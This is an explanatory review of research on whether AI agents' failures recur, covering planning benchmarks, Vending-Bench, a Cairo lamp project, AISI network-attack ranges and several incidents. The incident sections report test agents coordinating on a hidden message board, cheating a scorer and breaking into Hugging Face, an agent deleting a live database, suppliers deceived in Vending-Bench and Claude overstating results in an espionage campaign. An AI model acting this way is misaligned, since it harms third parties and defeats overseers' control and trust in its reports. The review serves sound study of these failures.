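Each model had a distinctive way of ending failed runs, which mostly stayed the same across settings. GPT-5.4 usually gave up, although its instructions stated that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching until it ran out of turns, and Llama 3.3 70B usually answered with a wrong value. These habits are systematic, but they describe what an agent does once it is lost, and two models with different habits may still get lost at the same point.

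### What models encode about their surroundings

An agent might choose badly because it has no accurate internal picture of its situation, or because it has one but fails to use it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tried to distinguish these two causes in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 1,040 questions about formally described planning problems, such as whether an action is possible now, what it would change, and whether a given situation can ever arise.

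The results fitted best with two separate abilities, judging single steps and working out what can be reached over many steps. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but barely improved the second. In the best-fitting statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of success on one ability multiplied by the chance on the other. An AI model with a 90% chance on one and a 20% chance on the other would therefore answer correctly 18% of the time, and perfecting the stronger ability would raise this only to 20%.

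The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a proposed answer was valid from the models' hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes a problem. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. On questions about the immediate result of an action, it was right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases it was right where the model was wrong. The models seem to encode a good deal about the next step that their answers do not reflect. On two of the three kinds of question about distant possibilities, the classifier was right only about 58% of the time, so the hidden states themselves appear to encode little about those possibilities. A trained classifier can detect information that the model cannot use, so these results are only suggestive evidence of what the models could do with better prompting or training.

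Qwen3.5-27B answered 57% of one set of reachability questions correctly on its own and 70% when Huang and colleagues gave it a complete list of the reachable situations. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. Whenever the program's list was correct, the model's answer was too. A search procedure can therefore make up for a model's poor search, but only if it starts from a correct description of the problem. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, which may not have this weakness.

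### Can language models plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues have long argued that language models cannot plan, though the title of their 2024 position paper adds that the models "can help planning" in what they call LLM-Modulo frameworks. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes the model in such a framework as an approximate source of knowledge that proposes plans for external verifiers to check. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine models with a conventional planning program and concluded that the models still needed to work with such programs.

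The best models have since caught up on the kind of test that supported this view. In classical planning, a file lists the objects, permitted actions, starting situation and goal, and the planner must find a valid sequence of actions. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems of this kind and tested models on them without tools. The stacking puzzles have up to 477 blocks, whereas those in PlanBench, the standard test from Kambhampati's group, have at most five. In a second version, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

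| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

These results are strong evidence against a fixed deficit. They also count against the broader claim of Wang, Wu and colleagues, because the models found these plans by written reasoning alone. Several plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729.

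The models' ability varies by domain, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where the best conventional planner solved 22. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can never come out. In the block-stacking puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch. This always works and needs hardly any foresight, so a high score on these puzzles is weaker evidence of looking ahead. The test also accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners remain much better at finding the shortest one.

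Names still affect the weaker models a great deal. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the terms in small block-stacking problems without changing anything else, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. A model that fails for this reason has trouble reading the problem, and restating the problem in familiar words may fix that.

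Search can also make up for a weak model. *GenePlan* (2026) used GPT-4o models in an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. It averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 matches the best known plan, compared with 0.93 for the conventional planner Fast Downward.

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, at least for problems that come with a complete description. Kambhampati's argument for external checking has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on a checking program to discard invalid plans. Such a program needs an exact list of the possible actions and their effects. In a retail system with broken tools, the agent has no such list and has to find out which actions work as it goes.

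## Vending-Bench and Memphis: whether mistakes recur in long projects

In the retail test with broken tools, agents that went off track rarely recovered within 100 turns. Running a business or managing workers takes much longer, so an agent has more time to notice a mistake, but the mistake can also do more damage. Such projects are expensive to repeat, so researchers usually have only a few runs from which to judge whether a mistake will recur.

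### How a late delivery ended a business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had nine language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders goods by email and sets prices. A second model, which stands in for a human or robot helper, stocks the machine and collects the cash. Each job is simple, but a run can last 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, though it can save notes.

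The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent ordered goods, assumed too soon that they had arrived, and told the helper to stock the machine. The helper reported errors because the goods were not there. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but the agent took the errors for a system failure. It also misremembered the rules, believing the business would fail after ten days without sales rather than after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees.

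The agent then searched for a support team that did not exist, sent urgent emails to "executives" and announced that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging the daily fee. Because the agent believed the business was closed, it concluded that someone was stealing the money and wrote to the FBI. After that, it refused every instruction to continue. By its own count, the agent had lost $24 to the supposed theft and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

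Other models made the same first mistake. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agents usually assumed the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. Their reactions differed. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote out its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up with about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused the supplier of fraud and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second over an order worth $272.50.

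So the misreading was a shared error, and the collapse that followed is a clear case of within-run dependence. A few agents recovered. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages, then noticed from the date of an old email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and started selling again.

### Large differences between runs of one model

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and measured its final net worth (cash plus unsold goods). Sonnet averaged $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Only three of its five runs made a profit, and these must have averaged at least $3,370. A person with no experience of the task reached $844 in a single five-hour attempt.

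Restarting would therefore have been a good remedy in the simulation, although the owner of a real shop cannot go back to the first day. If each new run had a 60% chance of making a profit, at least one of two runs would make a profit 84% of the time, and at least one of three 94% of the time. But five runs are too few to estimate the chance of a profit well.

Running out of memory seems to explain little about when the agents collapsed. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's 30,000 tokens of memory filled up with the average day on which it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Sonnet's memory filled up on day 51, but it sold goods until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, though its memory did not fill up until day 32. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000, which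 fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models did better when they saw fewer of their earlier answers.

These results make it unlikely that a full memory alone explains the collapses. But nine averages are limited evidence, and forgetting could still contribute. Once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and the agent may not need the lost information until weeks later.

### What newer models still get wrong

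The current version is harder. The simulation always covers a full year, and it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

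The best models no longer seem to collapse completely. The leaderboard lists a margin of $1,074 for Astra's average over five runs. If one of those runs had ended with no more than the initial $500, the standard error would have been at least $3,750. The margins for the next four models are also too narrow for any of them to have had such a run.

Weak business strategy has persisted. Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's average. Newer models do not always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than Opus 5, although the difference could be due to chance. All three models in that test also deceived suppliers, which is a failure of conduct, not ability. Opus 5.5, for example, made up price histories to bargain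 with.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It also recognised the test, recalled details from the original paper, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were tricks. If this suspicion made it cautious, the model might place larger orders in a real business.

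Andon Labs has since tested agents on real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help. All 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Astra ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing. These consistent losses may not reflect a systematic deficit, because 77 hours is very little time for a new business to become profitable and many people would have lost money too.

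### A real project rebuilt as a simulation

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, points out that it is hard to tell from an agent's final balance why it failed. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) instead studied a real project whose mistakes they could list. In October 2026 they had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two.

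Shops often lacked parts, and the workers made mistakes, but Sol's own decisions did more to limit the number of lamps. The first lamp worked well on a folding phone stand that cost 180 pounds. The shop had five, but Sol bought only one, although the workers reported spending just 3,045 pounds on the whole project. Sol also waited a day after the first lamp worked before sending a technician parts for more lights.

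Ahmed and Khalil then rebuilt the first two shifts as a simulation, in which another copy of Sol plays the workers, the shops and the city. The facts that the real workers observed are the same in every trial. Many facts they did not observe, such as the stock of other shops, depend on a random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random draws. The simulation also includes setbacks such as late taxis and misread instructions, at roughly the rates Ahmed and Khalil counted in the real chats.

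Ahmed and Khalil worked out a plan that delivers nine lamps. In the final version of the simulation, Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamps and Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 2.2. The table shows how many of each model's 15 trials repeated the mistakes of the real project. Each cell gives three counts: one by Ahmed and Khalil, one by a copy of Opus and one by a copy of Sol.

| Original failure | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
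|---|---|---|
| Refusing or buying too few ready-made stands, or improvising them | 9 / 10 / 12 | 6 / 7 / 13 |
| Having the lights wired too late | 5 / 10 / 10 | 2 / 5 / 5 |
| Ending the search while a scarce part was still available | 7 / 14 / 14 | 11 / 13 / 14 |
| Leaving no spare time for the delivery | 2 / 3 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 1 |

Both models often ended the search too early, so models from different companies seem to share this error. Estimates of how often Sol did it range from about half of its trials to nearly all of them, depending on who counted.

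The two model raters agreed with each other on 107 of the 120 labels, a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. They marked more failures than Ahmed and Khalil did, and agreed with them less (a kappa of 0.65 for the Opus rater and 0.50 for the Sol rater). All these labels are based on explanations of each trial written by another copy of Opus, so the raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong if an explanation misidentified the cause.

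### Which failures returned with the same seed

Ahmed and Khalil ran each model three times on each of five seeds, although Sol's three rounds used successive versions of the simulator. Three of Sol's failures recurred in every round: it wired late on seed 11, stopped searching for lights early on seed 13, and used makeshift stands on seed 14.

Some of these repeats could easily be chance. By Ahmed and Khalil's count, Sol had stand problems in nine of its 15 trials. If those nine had fallen at random, at least one seed would have had them in all three rounds about 75% of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the late wiring, which happened in only five trials. If those five had fallen at random, three would have landed on the same seed only about 11% of the time. Something about seed 11 probably made the mistake more likely.

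Ahmed and Khalil labelled Opus as ending its search early in all three trials on seeds 10 and 14. Opus did this in 11 of 15 trials overall, so chance would produce about two such seeds. The failure is still good evidence of a general habit, because it was common across seeds.

The number of lamps varied much more than the mistakes did. On seed 13, Opus delivered eight lamps in one trial and none in the other two. Differences between trials on the same seed account for 88% of the variance in its results. Taking the best of the three trials on each seed would raise its average from 2.2 lamps to 5.2, but none of the 15 trials reached nine. Retries would therefore help Opus a lot without removing the underlying weakness, and in the real project each retry would take several days and need another budget.

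A page of advice worked better than retries for Sol. When Ahmed and Khalil told it where to buy parts and who could wire them, and warned it about mistakes by earlier managers, its average rose from 1.0 to 9.2. Opus improved only to 4.6. They told it that stands were scarce but not where to find more, and it usually stopped after searching two or three districts. The advice was also based on Sol's mistakes, so it probably suited Sol better.

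Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that some of the resemblance to the real project is built into the simulation. Stands are scarce in the simulation because they were scarce in Cairo, so an agent that makes the same choices will meet the same obstacles. A worker's first request for an item also failed more often in the simulation (83% of the time) than in the real project (63%), which might have encouraged agents to give up.

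However, improvised stands caused the failure in 14 of Sol's 16 audited trials in an earlier simulator, which had different code and simulated workers. The mistake is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one simulator. It is less clear how often the mistake would recur with real workers, because Ahmed and Khalil have only one real attempt for comparison.

### Keeping only the suspected cause

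Sibling tasks change much more than a new seed does. *ProbeAgent* starts with a failed run and has a language model propose what the agent did wrong and under what condition. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the required report. A sibling task might instead ask for a database query and a different output format, but still require a saved file. The error recurs if the agent again stops without saving. A wrong calculation or a failed attempt to save does not count as a recurrence.

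The same agent then attempts the siblings, and another model judges whether the error has recurred. A sibling counts once, however many of the runs on it contain the error. The verdict depends on the share of siblings in which the error appears:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least three siblings tested, error in two-thirds or more | Agent behaviour |
| At least three tested, error in some but fewer than two-thirds | Weak recurrence |
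| At least three tested, error in none | Task-specific |
| Fewer than three tested | Unverified |

The researchers collected failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software on tasks from ten benchmarks. Of the 119 proposed explanations that reached sibling testing, 20 (17%) met the rule for agent behaviour, 26 (22%) recurred weakly and 48 (40%) did not recur. The other 25 had too few siblings to judge. Among the 94 with enough siblings, about half recurred at least once, but about one in five met the rule.

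A task-specific verdict can hide a mistake that the agent makes occasionally on every kind of task. If an agent makes an error in 10% of its runs, whatever the task, it has a 39% chance of avoiding the error in all nine runs (three on each of three sibling tasks), and the verdict would then be task-specific. An "agent behaviour" verdict does not mean that the agent fails every time. One bad run in three is enough for a sibling task to count, so an error that occurs in 30% of runs would receive this verdict about 73% of the time.

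An error may also fail to recur because the proposed explanation was wrong, so the siblings did not contain the real cause. Good siblings are also hard to build. In a manual check of 20 generated test environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format.

Few of these specific errors appeared in more than one agent, meaning a particular combination of model and software. The researchers sorted 1,244 failures into 565 groups with similar causes, and only 27 groups included failures from more than one agent. This probably understates how much agents have in common, because the grouping was so fine that 361 groups contained a single failure. Pairs of agents that differed only in model version or only in software were more likely to share at least one group. Four of these nine pairs did, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs.

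### What each kind of repetition can show

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | The whole task | Only chance events | A faulty or very hard task also fails every time |
| Rebuilt project | The goal and the known obstacles | Simulated people and many details of the setting | The simulation may force the original failure |
| Sibling task | The suspected cause | The subject, data or output format | A wrong diagnosis can look like a task-specific failure |

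The rates from these designs are not directly comparable. The 83% agreement between reruns of METR's tasks measures only whether each run passed or failed. ProbeAgent tests whether one particular mistake recurs in an unfamiliar setting, which is much stricter. An agent that failed every sibling task for new reasons would still count as not repeating its mistake.

The designs work best in combination. In *Vending-Bench*, reruns showed that Sonnet could run the business well, so its collapse was not inevitable. Only reading the trajectories showed that several models were misreading the same delivery date. A sibling task could then have tested whether the agents would again send workers too early, say to a building site where materials arrive in the afternoon.

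The early end to the search in Memphis would also be worth testing with a sibling task, one that drops the lamps and Cairo but keeps a scarce part that several distant suppliers stock. Ahmed and Khalil tested only the lamp project, so their results don't show whether Sol and Opus give up too soon on any long search or only when the missing item is a cheap phone stand.

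## Cyberattacks by agents: repeated attempts and human help

Breaking into a company's network is a long project too, but an attacker can often repeat it for little more than the price of computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far agents get on simulated networks. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

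### What the average hides

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. The figure for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

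| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the two versions of Mythos may not really differ on this network. The scores are also getting old, as AISI published no newer ones on its blog between late July and late October 2026. Today's leading models may well do better.

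The first version of Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Although its average attempt stopped partway, Mythos took over the whole network three times, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 66% of the time, and at least one of ten 97% of the time. At Kimi K3's rate of one in ten, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. The attacker can easily tell which attempt succeeded by seeing who controls the network, whereas success is often harder to identify in other kinds of work.

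### Where the other attempts stopped

If incomplete attempts stop at scattered points, retries should eventually get through. If they all stop at the same step, retries may achieve nothing.

The seven incomplete attempts by the first version of Mythos averaged about 18 steps. An agent on this network can keep trying until its computing budget runs out. If all the steps were equally hard and each used a random share of the budget, most incomplete attempts would end near the finish, around step 26. Some of the seven therefore probably got stuck at a hard step much earlier. The average doesn't show whether they got stuck at the same step.

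AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This result is similarly hard to interpret because it is an average over ten attempts. Every attempt may have stopped near step 11, or half may have stopped at step 5 and half at step 17. AISI also points out that progress curves do not show whether an agent lacks the skill for one step or cannot sustain a long plan.

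The clearest sign of a common barrier comes from a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos never completed it and got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections rather than the industrial ones. Repeated attempts did not get it past the weakness, whatever that was, but the next version of the model completed the network in three of ten attempts.

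### Failures that a larger budget removes

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos was still improving near that limit. No tested model has completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Every attempt would therefore have failed under a limit of 10 million tokens, much as attempts can fail under a short time limit.

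The same thing happened on one of AISI's shorter tests. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

AISI and the security company Irregular found that newer models kept improving at high budgets, while older ones gained less. The older agents in CodeTracer often spent extra rounds on repeated searches, so the difference suggests that newer models are better at recovering from dead ends.

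The computing is also cheap compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a low price helps an attacker only if the model has some chance of success. Ten attempts with DeepSeek cost about $12, but neither it nor the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 ever completed the network, and DeepSeek got less far on average.

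The agents in these tests were limited by their budgets, which an attacker can raise, and by hard stages that the weaker models could not get past. Detection did not limit them, because the networks had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a defended network, every retry would risk getting the attacker caught. AISI therefore does not claim that Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

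### A spying campaign with people in charge

AISI's agents worked alone, but real attackers can help theirs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

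Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They chose the targets, decided whether to move from one stage to the next, and approved which data to take.

Claude often overstated its results. It reported obtaining logins that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

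When an agent works alone, a false report of success can ruin everything that follows. The vending-machine agents, for example, ran into trouble after assuming that their goods had arrived. But a person can quickly check whether a login works. Claude made false reports often enough that they look systematic rather than random, so a restart would not have fixed the problem, but quick checks still caught them.

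An invented example shows how much this kind of help can add. Suppose a project has five stages, and the agent completes each one correctly 60% of the time but always reports success. Working alone, it gets all five right about 8% of the time. Suppose instead that a person checks the result of each stage and allows up to three attempts. The chance of completing a stage rises to 94%, and the chance of completing all five to 72%. The person makes about seven checks on average.

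A person can also make up for a stage that the agent always fails. If the agent can never complete one of the five stages, its overall chance of success stays at zero however often it retries. If the person does that stage by hand and checks the other four, the chance is about 77%. A systematic deficit that affects only one stage therefore gives little protection against attackers who have the missing skill, but much more against those who don't.

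The harm was limited for reasons that are only partly clear. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. The false reports also slowed the operators down. But Anthropic does not explain why most of the targets escaped. Their defences may have held, Claude may have lacked a necessary skill, or the operators may have lost interest.

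### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other companies could use to check its account or look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. LeCun accused the company of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also had to correct its first announcement, which greatly exaggerated how fast Claude sent requests.

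The figure of 80% to 90% calls for particular caution because Anthropic can see what Claude did, but not how much work the operators did elsewhere. The figure also does not measure how difficult or important each task was. Choosing a target may take a minute and matter more than hours of routine searching.

The basic pattern is more credible than the percentage, because it is unsurprising that a model did a lot of routine work, made false claims and had people checking it. Models have since completed entire attacks on AISI's networks, which makes it more plausible that a model could do most of the work, although those tests used newer models and undefended networks.

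### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to find a hidden piece of data by exploiting a specified weakness in a program.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

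Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the hidden data. Instead of giving up on the tasks they could not solve, the agents looked for ways to cheat, and they looked to Hugging Face's systems for clues about how the test was scored.

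Recurrent failure usually gives some protection, but in this case it gave persistent agents a reason to go far beyond their task.

### Attempts that did not start afresh

The odds of success over repeated attempts are usually calculated as if each attempt started from scratch. On the message board, agents could continue from where others had stopped. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer skipped checks that the first agent had already made, and later directed hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that originated with the newcomer.

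Even a failure that ended an agent's run could give the group useful information. One agent volunteered for a risky experiment that ended its run, and within about ten minutes others had warned everyone not to repeat it.

Successes spread in the same way. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join in. The attack involved more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before it began.

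Agents can be much more likely to complete an attack if they share their successes. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success. An agent that works alone and tries each step once will complete all five in about 1 of 100,000 runs. With 700 such agents, the chance that any of them finishes is about 0.7%. If they share every success, each step takes about ten attempts on average, so the group needs about 50 attempts in total. Sharing does not help with a step that none of the agents can do.

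METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. METR did not test this experimentally and acknowledges that much of the coordination may have been a distraction. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait.

Clearing the message board also failed to stop agents from building another. They had used the earlier board in May and June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it rebuilt the affected system. OpenAI resumed testing the next day, and by 8 July agents had built a new board. OpenAI notes in its technical report that the main model had trained while the earlier board existed. Erasing the messages did not remove what the model had learned to do.

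On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. The new model had no memory of the earlier runs, but it still benefited from them because its environment had not been fully cleaned.

### A mistake that the whole group shared

The message board spread errors as well as discoveries. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without solving it. But they believed the scorer would also check how they obtained it, because a paper about the test described such a check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed, but many spent days trying to defeat the one they expected. OpenAI concluded that all this activity did nothing to improve their scores.

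This is a clear case of a shared error, since the agents were mostly copies of one model and relied on the same paper. They were better at correcting mistakes that only one agent had made. When one agent used very little evidence to predict the time of the next wave of system resets, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong.

### What ended the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled enough to break in. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of a single server to having administrator access in several parts of the company's systems.

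Luck seems to have helped. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process shut them down. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the test and to an earlier message board, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents accidentally crashed a shared service by using it too heavily. After finding that agents had taken control of the service, staff made repairs and let testing resume. OpenAI shut the test down only after another alert, on 19 July.

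The agents could therefore try again after being detected, until someone decided to stop them. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these tests.

Ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents, although some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, and the group rejected a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. The agents' aim may have limited the damage more than their restraint did, because they were trying to get a better test score and had little reason to destroy what they found. An attacker who wanted to cause damage could have done much more with the same access.

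The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the conclusions about why agents acted as they did, because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and its staff caught that model making several errors. OpenAI also set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove confidential information, although METR states that nothing important was removed without disclosure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that the period covered was short.

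By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model, so nobody could run it again. A developer can shut a model down this way only while it controls every copy. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 for anyone to download, and no company can withdraw the copies people already have.

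## Irreversible mistakes and human correction in everyday use

Failed attempts often do an attacker little harm, but they can do serious harm to someone who uses an agent for ordinary work, such as by deleting data or paying the wrong person. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of finishing a task and a separate 1% chance of wiping the company's database. Over four runs, the chance of at least one success rises to 94%, but the chance of losing the database also rises to about 4%, and pass@k measures only the first of these.

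### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine for Railway, the company that hosted the database. The token gave full access to the account, and the agent used it to send one command that deleted the storage volume holding the live data.

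Railway carried out the command at once. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same instruction directly had no such delay, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The backups also disappeared from view. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer), wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it all took nine seconds.

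When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. It also said it "didn't verify" what its action would do, Information Age reported. The confession is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible one for almost any action. But the agent had to find the token, choose the command and name the volume, so a simple slip is unlikely. Abdelwahab thinks the agent misunderstood the system, since agents often don't grasp the difference between a test copy and the version a business depends on.

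Permissions mattered at least as much. The agent had far more access than its task required, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest token the easiest one to create. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but nothing enforced them. Nobody has reported rerunning the agent from the same starting point, so its mistake may be common or very rare. But any model would have had the same token and the same ability to delete instantly on every attempt.

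Railway later recovered all the data from a snapshot. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", but Tom's Hardware confirms the recovery. PocketOS was fortunate, because earlier that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, Railway had told another customer that the same command deleted a volume permanently. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer who had lost data through a command inside the database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, and support replied that these were "two very different scenarios".

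An agent can also delete data despite a rule against making changes. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change the live system. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which relied on Lemkin's posts. Although the agent had been told about the freeze, it evidently still had the ability to change the live system.

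In the second case, the developer Alexey Grigorev made a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Fortune (2026) reported that this led the automation to confuse real systems with duplicates it could safely delete. It erased a live website, including a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later restored with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. A second agent on the same laptop would have started with the same wrong information, so a restart or a vote among agents would have offered little protection.

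### Destructive actions in runs that passed

News reports cannot show how often agents make such mistakes. Rahman and colleagues therefore searched their 2,518 annotated runs for unsafe actions, including runs in which the agent had solved the task. A keyword search picked out candidates. A language model then read each full run and judged whether the action was necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

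The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65 unsafe actions, or about 2.6 per hundred runs. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In one run that still counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

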